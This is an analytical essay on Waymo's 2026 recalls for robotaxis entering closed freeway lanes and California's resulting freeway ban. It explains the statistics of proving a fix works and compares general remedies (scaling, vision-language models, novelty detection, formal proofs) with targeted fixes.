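Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. Its new software made three main changes: it recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Giving these zones more weight helps only if the car recognises them, and slowing down can limit the harm when the car is uncertain and has already driven into one.

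The company began installing the update on 16 June and started to resume freeway driving on 25 June, four days before the last car had the new software. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) dates the return to July, and Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* describes a gradual return in late July. All three dates could be right if Waymo started with a few cars or without passengers. In that case, the new software had been used for much less freeway driving by autumn than the June date suggests.

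### Eleven more in the autumn

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

On 6 November, a Waymo car made a different kind of mistake on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The California Highway Patrol was conducting a traffic break, and the Waymo car tried to pass the police cars and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Hogan explains that in a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic. A traffic break may have no cones or closure signs, so software that recognises those reliably could still fail if it doesn't respond correctly to how the police cars are moving.

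The same day, Waymo changed its operations to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the new recall report, quoted in Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026). Wilkins calls the change a software update, while Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) describes it as a change to the operating domain, which fits the quoted words better. On 9 November, three more cars entered freeway lanes closed off with cones. If the change worked by steering cars away from a list of known closures, a single missing closure could explain all three incidents.

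On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added a restriction to Waymo's permit that bars the company's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, for both testing and service. The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment. CBS News reports that, according to the DMV, the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action for the events in May. In April, the DMV had adopted new rules that strengthened its oversight and enforcement (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

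The order has no end date. Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road before the DMV decides whether they may return. After the spring events, Waymo itself decided when its cars were ready.

The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo also stopped offering freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. A spokesperson said freeway testing would continue with trained specialists at the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

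On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 events. Waymo had no final remedy when it filed, and Rivers reported on 30 November that the company was still working on one. In the meantime, Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways.

### Did the June fix fail?

The 11 events show that Waymo's cars could still enter closed freeway lanes. Several faults can produce that behaviour, so the fault from the spring may already have been fixed.

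The June software may have corrected only some of the original cases, or it may have worked until a later release broke it. The autumn closures may also have differed in a way that neither the old nor the new software could handle. The two recalls also covered different sets of cars. Recall 26E035, in June, covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, because only those cars could drive on freeways without a driver. The November recall also includes the sixth generation, and Waymo hasn't said whether the sixth-generation software contained the same changes.

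The two recalls also describe the behaviour differently. In June, the danger was that a car might enter a construction zone and drive through it "at speed". The Straits Times describes the November defect as a car entering a closed lane and continuing to drive. Perhaps the cars now slowed down after entering, which would mean that part of the June remedy worked. That would make the zones safer for workers, even though each incident would still count as an entry. Checking this would require the speeds in the autumn events, which aren't public.

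Phil Koopman has a broader explanation. According to Clubic, which cites an interview with The Verge, he thinks Waymo's cars have had trouble with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since the company moved to end-to-end AI. A network that learned from examples may well treat a wide gap between cones as an ordinary opening. But this doesn't explain why six cars in Phoenix drove past signs at a closed ramp. According to Waymo's June report, the software may also have recognised a construction zone but given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, which would be a problem of priorities.

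Engineers could distinguish these explanations by replaying the autumn events on three versions of the software: the one from before June, the June release, and the one the car was running at the time. If the car enters the closed lane with all three, the June fix never covered that case. If it stays out with the June release but enters with the later version, a later change broke the fix. If it stays out only with the oldest version, the June release introduced the fault. The cause may differ between events, so engineers should replay all 11 before choosing a remedy.

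### How many clean miles are enough

Suppose a company wants to show from road driving alone that a fault has become rare. If the fault occurs at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without seeing it is (1 − r)ⁿ. For small r, this is almost exactly e^(−rn).

A clean record over n miles has a 5% chance of occurring when e^(−rn) = 0.05. Then rn = ln 20, or about 3, so the rate r is about 3/n. At any higher rate, a clean record would be less likely. After n miles without an event, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

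To show that a fault arises less than once per million miles, a fleet must drive three million miles without it. The requirement rises to 30 million miles for a rate below once per ten million. If the fault appears during the test, the fleet needs more miles to support the same claim.

| Events during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below one per million | Miles needed to show a rate below one per ten million |
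|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 30 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 47 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 63 million |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 78 million |

Only miles on which the fault could appear should count, and a car on a city street can't enter a closed freeway lane. A fleet that drives four million miles a week covers three million miles of all kinds in about five days. If one mile in 20 is on a freeway (an invented share), the fleet drives 200,000 freeway miles a week, so it needs 15 weeks to cover three million freeway miles and almost three years to cover 30 million.

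The reported autumn events begin on 1 October, 14 weeks after Waymo began to resume freeway driving. If there were none before then, and the fleet drove 200,000 freeway miles a week throughout, it had driven 2.8 million freeway miles without an event by the end of September. By the rule of three, Waymo could have claimed that its cars entered closed lanes less than about once per million freeway miles. Over the next 40 days, the fleet would have driven about 1.1 million freeway miles and entered closed lanes 11 times.

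The arithmetic is right in both periods, but the rule assumes a constant rate. The rate can change with a new software release, new roads or a season with more roadworks. Engadget reports that Waymo expanded its service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August, which may have exposed its cars to new kinds of closures. Strictly speaking, clean miles are evidence only about the software that drove them and the conditions at the time. A company that releases new software every month might never collect 30 million freeway miles on one version.

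Supervised testing is slower still. Fifty test cars each driving 400 freeway miles a day would need 150 days to cover three million miles and more than four years to cover 30 million. California's order protects road workers from the driverless cars, but it also removes most of the driving that could show whether a new fix works.

Engineers therefore can't rely alone on miles driven without a repeat of the error. If they know exactly why the cars drove between the cones, and the new software keeps them out in replays, simulated variants and track tests, they have good reason to expect an improvement before the fleet has driven far. The strength of that evidence depends on whether they have found the right cause, and it's unclear whether Waymo had done so for closed lanes.

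### Why 13 events are not 13 trials

The rule of three also assumes that events are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more likely. The spring events weren't independent, since one happened on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May.

All the cars ran similar software, so if one misread a closure, the next to arrive would probably misread it too. If all seven cars on 18 May came to the same closure, the count mostly reflects how many Waymo cars used that road that night. The record would then contain three failures, one on each date, repeated a varying number of times.

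This makes the original rate much more uncertain. If 13 independent events happen in some period, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is 7 to 22, and the upper end is about three times the lower end. For three independent events, the interval is 0.6 to 8.8, and the upper end is about 14 times the lower end.

It also changes how long a fleet must drive without an event before anyone can conclude that a fix has helped. The spring events fell within 38 days. If they were 13 independent events, the rate was about one every three days, and nine days without an event would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. If they were three independent occasions, it would take 38 days. Even 38 days is optimistic, because the calculation treats the old rate as exactly known.

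Waymo's first set of measures would have looked successful by the nine-day standard. The June report lists no entries for the 28 days between 19 April and 18 May, but then seven cars drove between the cones. The restrictions on freeway driving may partly explain the gap.

The autumn events have the same problem. Three happened on 9 November, and the three entries near Burlingame on 5 November are probably among the eight that Waymo counted up to 6 November. If so, the 11 events happened on at most seven occasions.

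Comparing the two periods doesn't give a clear answer either. Waymo launched its freeway service in late 2025, so the 13 spring events in Arizona and California came from about six months of freeway driving, or about two a month. The 11 autumn events came from the four and a half months after freeway driving resumed, or about 2.4 a month. The monthly rate didn't fall, but the fleet and its service area had grown, so the rate per freeway mile may have fallen. The spring count may also be too low, because Waymo's committee considered "other events" that the report doesn't list. To compare the rates, we would need the freeway miles driven and the number of separate closures the cars encountered in each period.

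### Comparing the fleet with human drivers

Waymo defends its overall record with a much larger body of evidence. It claims that its driverless cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo reported that the cars had driven more than 200 million miles by August 2026.

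Analysts make such a comparison by dividing the number of crashes of a given severity by the number of miles driven, for both robotaxis and human drivers on similar roads. The human rate is harder to calculate because many people settle minor crashes without calling the police, while robotaxi companies have to report crashes to NHTSA. Analysts therefore have to estimate how many human crashes are missing from the records. This affects the 82% figure more than the 95% figure, because few serious crashes go unreported.

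The human and Waymo miles also have to be driven in comparable conditions. Waymo suspends service in some storms, so its cars skip some of the most dangerous hours, when many people still have to drive. A fair human crash rate would leave those hours out. Freeway miles need to be compared separately because freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets but higher speeds. Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 15 metropolitan areas and paused them twice in 2026, so its record probably provides much less evidence about freeways than one would expect from 200 million miles.

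The result also depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. An average over all drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. That average is a reasonable standard for deciding whether robotaxis make the roads safer overall. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would crash less often, so Waymo's advantage over that driver would be smaller.

These problems would have to be very large to reverse the result. If the true human crash rate were half the rate Waymo used, its cars would still have 64% fewer injury crashes and 90% fewer serious ones. The claim comes from the company, but the Los Angeles Times' own analysis of federal data, reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that the crash rate per million miles is falling.

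Fatal crashes are too rare for an equally firm conclusion. Suppose human drivers are involved in one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Even if a robotaxi fleet had driven 200 million miles without one, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1.5 per 100 million miles for the fleet's rate, and that limit is above the human rate.

Raw crash counts can mislead in the other direction. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 536 of the 572 crashes with self-driving vehicles in California in 2026, as of 19 November. That is 94%, but if Waymo also drove 94% of the self-driving miles, its crash rate would equal the average of the other companies. The count also doesn't show who caused each crash. In Los Angeles, crashes involving Waymo tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road, but if its cars drove four times as many miles, the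 rate per mile fell by a quarter.

### A good average and a dangerous fault

The 11 autumn entries caused no collisions, so they don't appear in the crash comparison. Even a fault that does cause crashes can cause too few to change the average noticeably. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles (an invented rate) and Waymo's cars have 82% fewer, or 0.72. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would then have about 150 injury crashes a year. If cars in closed lanes caused one more, the total would be 151 and the reduction would still round to 82%.

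So Waymo can be right about its overall record while the DMV is right about the freeways. An average combines risks to different people, and fewer crashes in the city don't protect a road worker standing behind a row of cones who expects no traffic there. At the same time, 11 entries without a collision are no reason to doubt that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than human drivers.

The lack of collisions is weak evidence that the entries were harmless. If each entry carried a 24% chance of a collision, 11 in a row would still end without one about 5% of the time. If the 11 entries were only seven independent occasions, the risk per occasion could be as high as 35% by the same calculation. The true risk is probably far lower, since the cars can still detect workers and vehicles in front of them. Hogan makes a similar point about the traffic break, saying he doesn't expect the outcome would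 have been "too bad". But 11 events are too few to confirm that the risk is low, so that judgement relies on how well the cars avoid obstacles in general.

To decide whether the cars can return, the DMV could ask how many different closures they have encountered on the current software and how many they entered. By the rule of three, Waymo's cars would need to pass 3,000 different closures without entering any to show that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. Sending 3,000 cars past the same closure would mostly test how they respond to that one row of cones. Waymo could collect evidence from different closures much faster by routing its supervised cars past scheduled roadworks every night than by driving millions of ordinary freeway miles. The cars would still meet few traffic breaks, so Waymo would have to test their response to those mostly on a closed course and in simulation.

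## Proposals for a general remedy, and why none has sufficed

A fix that keeps a car out of closed freeway lanes does not help it handle towed trucks or flooded roads. A general remedy would reduce many such faults, including ones nobody has found yet. Developers and researchers have proposed four: training larger models on more data, adding models that can reason about unfamiliar scenes, slowing the car whenever a scene is unfamiliar, and proving mathematically that the car drives safely.

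### More data and end-to-end training

Tesla and the British developer Wayve train their driving networks end to end, so the networks learn from recorded driving what engineers would otherwise have to specify. Tesla's Elon Musk has called cameras and neural networks the only way to a "generalized solution to self-driving", in a post quoted by Jalopnik. The best argument for end-to-end training is that one training run can improve the car's response to situations that no engineer has listed.

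Teslarati's *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection* (2026) describes an incident in a clip Tesla shared in October. A car using Full Self-Driving (FSD) had started to cross a junction when another driver ran a stop sign. The Tesla braked hard in the middle and let the other car pass. Cruise's robotaxi also braked in the middle of a junction in 2022, but it stopped in the path of an oncoming vehicle, and they collided. A simple rule always to stop, or always to keep going, would have been wrong in one of the two cases. A network trained on many near misses may learn to distinguish them, but one clip that Tesla chose to publish doesn't show how often the network succeeds.

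Tesla also claims that cars using FSD were 4.1 times less likely to crash than manually driven ones over 100 million kilometres in Europe. Drivers supervised the software throughout, so the figure measures the software and the driver together. Joey Klender of Teslarati, who uses FSD for about 76% of his driving, lists five recurring problems that still make him take over.

Waymo has published better evidence that scale helps. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how a driving model improves with more training computation. They trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million adjustable weights, on data from 447,000 hours (5.6 million miles) of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. Each model received five seconds of a scene, as a list of road users, lanes and traffic lights, and forecast how eight road users would move over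 the next 11 seconds.

During training, a model pays a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to the movement that actually happened. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and 2.3 if it was only 10%. Baniodeh and colleagues found that the average penalty L fell along a smooth curve as the amount of computing C grew:

L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞

Here b is negative, so the first term shrinks as computing increases, but L∞ remains as a lower limit. Forecasts improved for cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

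To test whether better forecasts meant better driving, Baniodeh and colleagues adapted the models to plan a car's path along a given route. Each model drove through 30-second simulated scenes, choosing a path ten times a second from 128 candidates. A scene counted as a failure if the car travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had, or if it caused a collision. Failures also fell steadily with more computing, whereas earlier studies had often found that models with better forecasts didn't drive better. But the count combines all three kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer collisions.

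The curve for failures has a floor as well. Some of it may be real unpredictability, since a model can't detect a decision to turn that the driver hasn't yet made. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the limited dataset and the short list of facts that perception passes on also contribute to the floor in the forecasts. Supporters of end-to-end training can fairly cite the suspicion about the list, because a network that starts from raw sensor data doesn't depend on one.

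Approaching the floor takes a lot of computing. If each tenfold increase in computing removed a fifth of the failures above the floor (an invented fraction), halving those failures would take about 1,300 times the computing. In the study, the best model size grew in proportion to C^0.63 and the best amount of data to C^0.44, where C is the amount of computing. If those trends continued, the model would have to be about 90 times larger and use about 23 times as much data, or 130 million miles.

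Waymo has already driven more miles than that without anyone at the wheel. However, Baniodeh and colleagues used only human driving, to ensure good examples, and driverless recordings include the software's own mistakes. Waymo therefore uses an AI program called the Critic to flag poor driving, then generates better alternatives as training data. A much larger model also wouldn't fit on a car's computer, so Waymo trains a large "teacher" model, then trains a smaller "student" to reproduce its outputs.

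The study can't show what happens to rare faults. A situation that arises once per hundred million miles had about a 5% chance of appearing in 5.6 million miles of data. The total number of failures can also fall even when a new model introduces errors. If a larger model fails in 60 test scenes instead of 100, it may have corrected 40 failures and added none, or corrected 55 and added 15 in scenes that the smaller model handled correctly.

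### Tesla's red lights and wrong lanes

Tesla has far more driving data than Waymo, but its system has still made mistakes in very ordinary traffic. On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million vehicles equipped with FSD over traffic violations. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, 14 of them crashes, and 23 injuries. Most often, a car ran a red light or moved into an oncoming lane.

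Some of the cars appear to have stopped completely at a red light and then driven on. Their software may have identified the light correctly at first, so the fix could differ from one for a light the software never detected. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter of 3 December, asked Tesla what the software had perceived before each crash, whether that conflicted with its map, and whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time. By then the agency had 62 complaints, four media reports and 14 crash reports, and had added railway crossings to the alleged defect.

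Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since addressed the problem there, but didn't describe how. If Tesla changed the software's behaviour only at that junction, the fix was narrow for a system meant to handle any junction.

The reports don't include a failure rate. To calculate one, NHTSA would need the miles driven with FSD engaged, which it has requested. The investigation includes old versions that Tesla may have improved since, but many drivers who brake in time probably never file a complaint. Whatever the rate, Tesla almost certainly has plenty of recordings of red lights. It may lack recordings of particular confusing junctions, but a general remedy was supposed to reduce the need for those.

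The investigation has moved slowly. According to an NHTSA deadline memo (2026), Tesla still had 8,313 records to review by hand on 12 January 2026 because its keyword search had returned many reports unrelated to traffic violations. Electrek (2026) reported that the agency extended the deadline for video and other crash data from 19 January to 9 March. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) mentions a series of meetings between Tesla and the agency. A Digital Trends timeline that runs to the Fairfield crash of 13 October 2026 shows neither an upgrade nor a closure of the case.

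The investigation covered by Insurance Journal concerned Smart Summon, a Tesla feature that moves a parked car to its owner. NHTSA closed it after Tesla had made six separate updates, some of which addressed errors caused by snow or condensation on the cameras. According to Electrek, the sixth update, on 20 November 2025, added a second source of object detections from a separate neural network. Tesla is betting on a general solution, but it was still correcting this one feature step by step.

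### Models that reason about a scene

A vision-language model learns from images and text, and it can describe a picture and answer questions about it. Because its training covers much more than driving, it has probably learned that burning cars are dangerous, whereas a driving network may never have encountered one. In Waymo's example of a vehicle on fire, the lanes beside it may be physically clear, so an ordinary planner could drive past. The vision-language model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route.

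General knowledge could help with many of the faults that have led to recalls. Most people who see cones across a lane, a flooded street or smoke pouring over a road know at once not to drive in, even if they have never been in that situation. General knowledge might help a car the first time it encounters something, whereas more driving data helps mainly with what the fleet has already encountered.

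The main practical problem with vision-language models is speed. Waymo says they are too slow for real-time control and poor at spatial reasoning, so it uses them only to give "hints" to faster software. Suppose the model interprets the scene once a second (an invented rate) and the car is travelling at 14 metres a second. The model has about ten chances to recognise a fire visible from 140 metres away, but if a child steps out 14 metres ahead, the car may reach her before the model has finished once. The slow model is therefore useful for floods, closures and fires, which usually leave more time, but the faster software has to respond to the child without its help.

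Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) connects reasoning more directly to the choice of path. People and an automated system label driving recordings with reasoning traces, written accounts of why the car should act in a certain way. Engineers train the model on examples and then with reinforcement learning, and another language model evaluates its reasoning. The developers have tested it in a car.

Written explanations from the driving model could make errors easier to locate. If the model outputs "the right lane is open" beside a row of cones, it has misread the scene. If it outputs "the right lane is closed" and enters the lane anyway, the error is in its choice of path. But a sensible explanation may have had little influence on the path. Engineers could test for this by changing "closed" to "open" in the explanation, leaving the images alone, and checking whether the path changes. Grading the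 explanations with a language model can't replace this test, because it wouldn't show whether they affected the path.

The software also has to keep acting on a correct interpretation. Waymo's example for its vision-language model is a police officer directing traffic by hand at the site of a collision. When Waymo published this example in August 2026, its cars still had the defect that could make them drive off after first obeying an officer. The model may have interpreted the officer's signal correctly, since the cars did stop at first.

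Waymo described this architecture in December 2025, and its cars drove into closed freeway lanes the following spring and autumn. The company hasn't said whether the vision-language model was running in those cars or what hints it produced. Without a comparison of the same cars with and without the model, nobody outside Waymo can tell how many errors it prevents.

### Slowing down for the unfamiliar

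One proposed remedy is for the car to detect that a scene is unusual and slow down, even if it can't interpret the scene. A single detector could then cover thousands of situations that nobody has described. One method is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. Their forecasts of where a cyclist will be in three seconds might differ by 30 centimetres on a familiar street but by four metres if the cyclist is towing a sofa, and the car could treat the larger disagreement as a signal to slow down.

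Another method uses the numerical summary that a network computes for every scene. Engineers store the summaries of the training scenes, and the car measures how far the current scene's summary is from the nearest stored ones. A large distance suggests that the network has had little training on similar scenes.

Both methods can fail on scenes that only look ordinary. A closed freeway lane beyond a wide gap in the cones looks much like any empty lane. Several networks trained on the same data may all agree that it is open, and the scene's numerical summary may be close to thousands of familiar ones. Conversely, a man in a dinosaur costume on the pavement is very unusual but needs no special response.

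The harder choice is how sensitive to make the alarm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet drives a million miles and checks for unfamiliar scenes every tenth of a mile, which makes ten million checks. A hundred scenes are both unfamiliar and dangerous, and one in ten of those leads to a collision unless the car brakes. But one in every 500 false alarms causes a rear-end collision.

| Detector | Dangerous scenes missed | False alarms | Collisions after a miss | Collisions after a false alarm | Total collisions |
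|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Strict threshold | 30 | 100 | 3 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Loose threshold | 5 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 20 | 20.5 |

With the loose threshold, the detector catches 95 of the 100 dangerous scenes and wrongly flags only one ordinary scene in a thousand. But ordinary scenes are so much more common that there are twice as many collisions in total as with no detector. The strict threshold misses six times as many dangerous scenes but cuts collisions by two-thirds.

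If the car eases off instead of braking, perhaps one false alarm in 10,000 leads to a collision. The loose threshold would then leave only 1.5 collisions in total, provided easing off still prevented every collision in the scenes that threshold catches. Easing off might work for a closure 150 metres ahead but not for a chain at 15 metres. A car could therefore ease off at a weak alarm and brake only at a strong one.

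Experience on real roads has been less encouraging. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's detector for poor camera visibility, a narrower version of the same idea, failed to warn drivers in time. The Waymo car that asked for help at a school bus in Austin was right to be cautious, but it got a wrong answer. The San Francisco power cut made every dark junction unusual at the same time, so the cars' caution added to the congestion.

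### Proving that a car is safe

Testing covers only the situations that somebody tries, but a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many, such as every combination of speeds at which one car can follow another. The proof for Mobileye's RSS rules, for example, shows that a car obeying them won't hit the vehicle ahead, so it replaces any number of separate fixes for that kind of collision.

The proof assumes that the car measures distances and speeds correctly, that its brakes deliver the expected force, and that the driver ahead brakes no harder than a set limit. Engineers can allow for some measurement error. If the lead car's true speed may be 2 metres a second below the measured one, the rule can use the lower speed and require a longer gap. But the rule needs a maximum error, and a learned perception system doesn't guarantee one. A fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without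 exceeding an assumed limit to show, from that record alone, that perception exceeds it less than once per ten million miles. The developer therefore still needs statistics, but to answer a narrower question than whether the whole car is safe.

Assumptions about other people are just as important. A planner could calculate every position a pedestrian could physically reach and accept only paths that avoid them all. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres a second, needs 17.5 metres to stop, and is approaching a pedestrian on the pavement. When the car is last able to stop before reaching her, it is 1.75 seconds away. Walking at 1.5 metres a second, she could cover 2.6 metres in that time. The car would therefore have to slow down for everyone within 2.6 metres of its path, which on a narrow street could mean nearly everyone on the nearest pavement.

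To let the car drive normally, engineers can assume that people who face away from the road won't step into it. The proof then holds only if those people behave as assumed. Whether to make this assumption is a judgement about acceptable risk that can't be settled mathematically.

Engineers can also prove properties of the neural network itself. A verification program works with a range of inputs instead of a single image. Suppose one unit in the network calculates 2x − y, where x can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and y from 0.1 to 0.3. Its output must be between 0.5 and 1.1. The program carries such ranges through all the layers. If the score for "cyclist" stays above every other score across the final ranges, the network will label every image within the starting ranges as a cyclist.

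This can guarantee that slight noise in an image won't make the network miss a particular cyclist, but not that the network will recognise other cyclists, because no formula specifies which of all possible images contain one. The ranges also tend to widen from layer to layer, so the program may fail to prove something true, especially for a large network.

A safety proof covers only the harms specified in it. A car proven never to hit another vehicle can still drive into floodwater or pass a stopped school bus.

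### A thousand rare faults

A common argument against a quick remedy is that there are too many rare faults. Suppose the software has 1,000 types of fault. The most common occurs once per million miles, the second half as often, the third a third as often, and so on. Together they cause 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5, events per million miles.

The ten most common types account for about 2.9 of these events, so removing them leaves 61% of the total. Removing the hundred most common leaves 31%. To eliminate 90% of the events, engineers would have to remove more than 470 types. The 470th type occurs once per 470 million miles, so a fleet driving four million miles a week would encounter it about once every two and a quarter years.

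This is only an illustration, and no company has published the real distribution. The result depends heavily on how quickly the rates fall:

| How often the i-th fault occurs | Events left after removing the 10 commonest types | Events left after removing the 100 commonest types |
|---|---|---|
| All equally often | 99% | 90% |
| In proportion to 1/i | 61% | 31% |
| In proportion to 1/i² | 6% | 0.5% |

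If the rates fall as fast as in the last row, ordinary targeted fixes would soon solve most of the problem. Waymo could estimate its own distribution by sorting its recorded errors by cause, but this would show only how often each cause produces errors, not how much harm they do. A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian only once, and that did more damage than years of cars blocking lanes.

The argument also assumes that engineers remove faults one type at a time, so it does not apply to a remedy that lowers many rates at once. If a better model halved every rate in the 1/i example, it would remove as many events as fixing the 24 most common types, without anyone having to identify them. Halving every rate and also fixing the ten most common types would leave 30% of the events, about as many as would remain after fixing the 100 most common types one by one. It is therefore worth combining general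 improvements with targeted fixes.

### Side effects, missing standards and shared blind spots

Any remedy that works through retraining can affect behaviour elsewhere. Suppose each fix in the 1/i example has a 5% chance of introducing a new fault that occurs once per million miles. Each fix then adds an average of 0.05 events per million miles. Fixing the most common fault is clearly worthwhile because it removes one event per million miles. Fixing the 20th removes only 0.05, so there is no gain on average, and each later fix makes the car slightly worse on average. Better testing can matter as much as better fixes. If regression tests catch nine out of ten new faults before release, fixes remain worthwhile up to about the 200th.

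A general improvement carries a similar risk because it changes the car's behaviour in many situations at once. Waymo, for example, found that its new forecasting method led cars to drive past school buses.

Training also needs a way to score driving, and no complete written standard of good driving exists. Even the 200 or so rules that nuTonomy's developers had in mind would leave much to judgement. Baniodeh and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing each simulated drive with a human one. This works reasonably well with trained safety drivers, but a car can pass while copying a driver's mistake, as long as it doesn't cause a collision.

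Even a precise law doesn't ensure that a car obeys it. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reports that US regulators are examining a claim that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed posted limits near schools. According to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026), the claim comes from a petition that relies on three social media videos, and the regulator, NHTSA, counts four incidents in a fleet of roughly 1,000 cars. Nobody has reported a crash or an injury. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open a formal investigation.

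Four incidents are weak evidence, and the cause is unknown. The cars may have missed the signs, or learned from people who drive too fast past schools. In the second case, engineers could add a firm speed cap wherever a school-zone limit applies. But they have no set distance for how much room to leave a child bouncing a ball on the pavement, so they would have to rely on examples or their own judgement.

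Finally, a monitor may have the same blind spots as the software it monitors. Waymo uses the same foundation model to build its driving software, the simulator that tests it and the Critic that looks for errors. Waymo warns that without a robust critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". Suppose the Critic usually misses 10% of driving errors. It would catch about 90 of 100 entries into closed lanes if its misses were unrelated to the driving software's mistakes, but at most 20 if it also mistook 80 of those lanes for open ones. The simulator might not help either, because a model that represents lane closures poorly may also generate unrealistic ones.

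These checks can still be useful despite sharing a model. The full-size Critic is too large to run in a car, so it may recognise things that the onboard software misses. A program that reviews a recording can also use what happened next, such as the road workers who came into view 200 metres beyond the cones. Waymo's monitoring caught one of the early school-bus violations, although engineers recognised the fault behind it only later.

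### Has scale already replaced separate fixes?

Supporters of large models can reply that the general remedy is already working, and that critics notice only the faults that remain. According to Waymo, early developers used separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and tell when a light turned green. Waymo calls the result "modular spaghetti" that becomes impossible to maintain at scale, and has replaced many of these modules with a few large models. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo trains the foundation model behind its commercial fleet end to end, as Tesla and Wayve do.

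Good evidence supports part of this reply. In the study by Baniodeh and colleagues, more computing improved forecasts for every main type of road user without a separate repair for each, and it reduced failures in simulated driving. The argument from rare faults leaves out this kind of broad improvement. Waymo's low crash rate is consistent with it too, but better sensors, maps, rules and limits on operation may also have contributed, so we can't tell from the crash rate how much is due to scale.

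Scale has also changed how engineers make targeted fixes. At Waymo, the Critic flags a bad manoeuvre, software generates a better one, and engineers retrain the model and test it in simulation. One release can include corrections for many errors, and each correction may help in similar scenes. This is faster than writing a new rule for every error. But the process still starts with a noticed error, and Waymo has also continued to use map changes, weather limits, changed priorities and a ban on freeway driving.

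A company could test how many faults a larger model avoids without targeted fixes. It could collect recordings of 100 known types of fault, remove every similar scene from the training data, and train a small and a large model on what remains. If the large model avoids 60 of the faults and the small one only 20, greater scale has prevented 40. The company should also count the faults that appear only in the large model. Repeating the test with a still larger model would show whether the remaining faults keep disappearing or engineers will have to keep fixing them separately.
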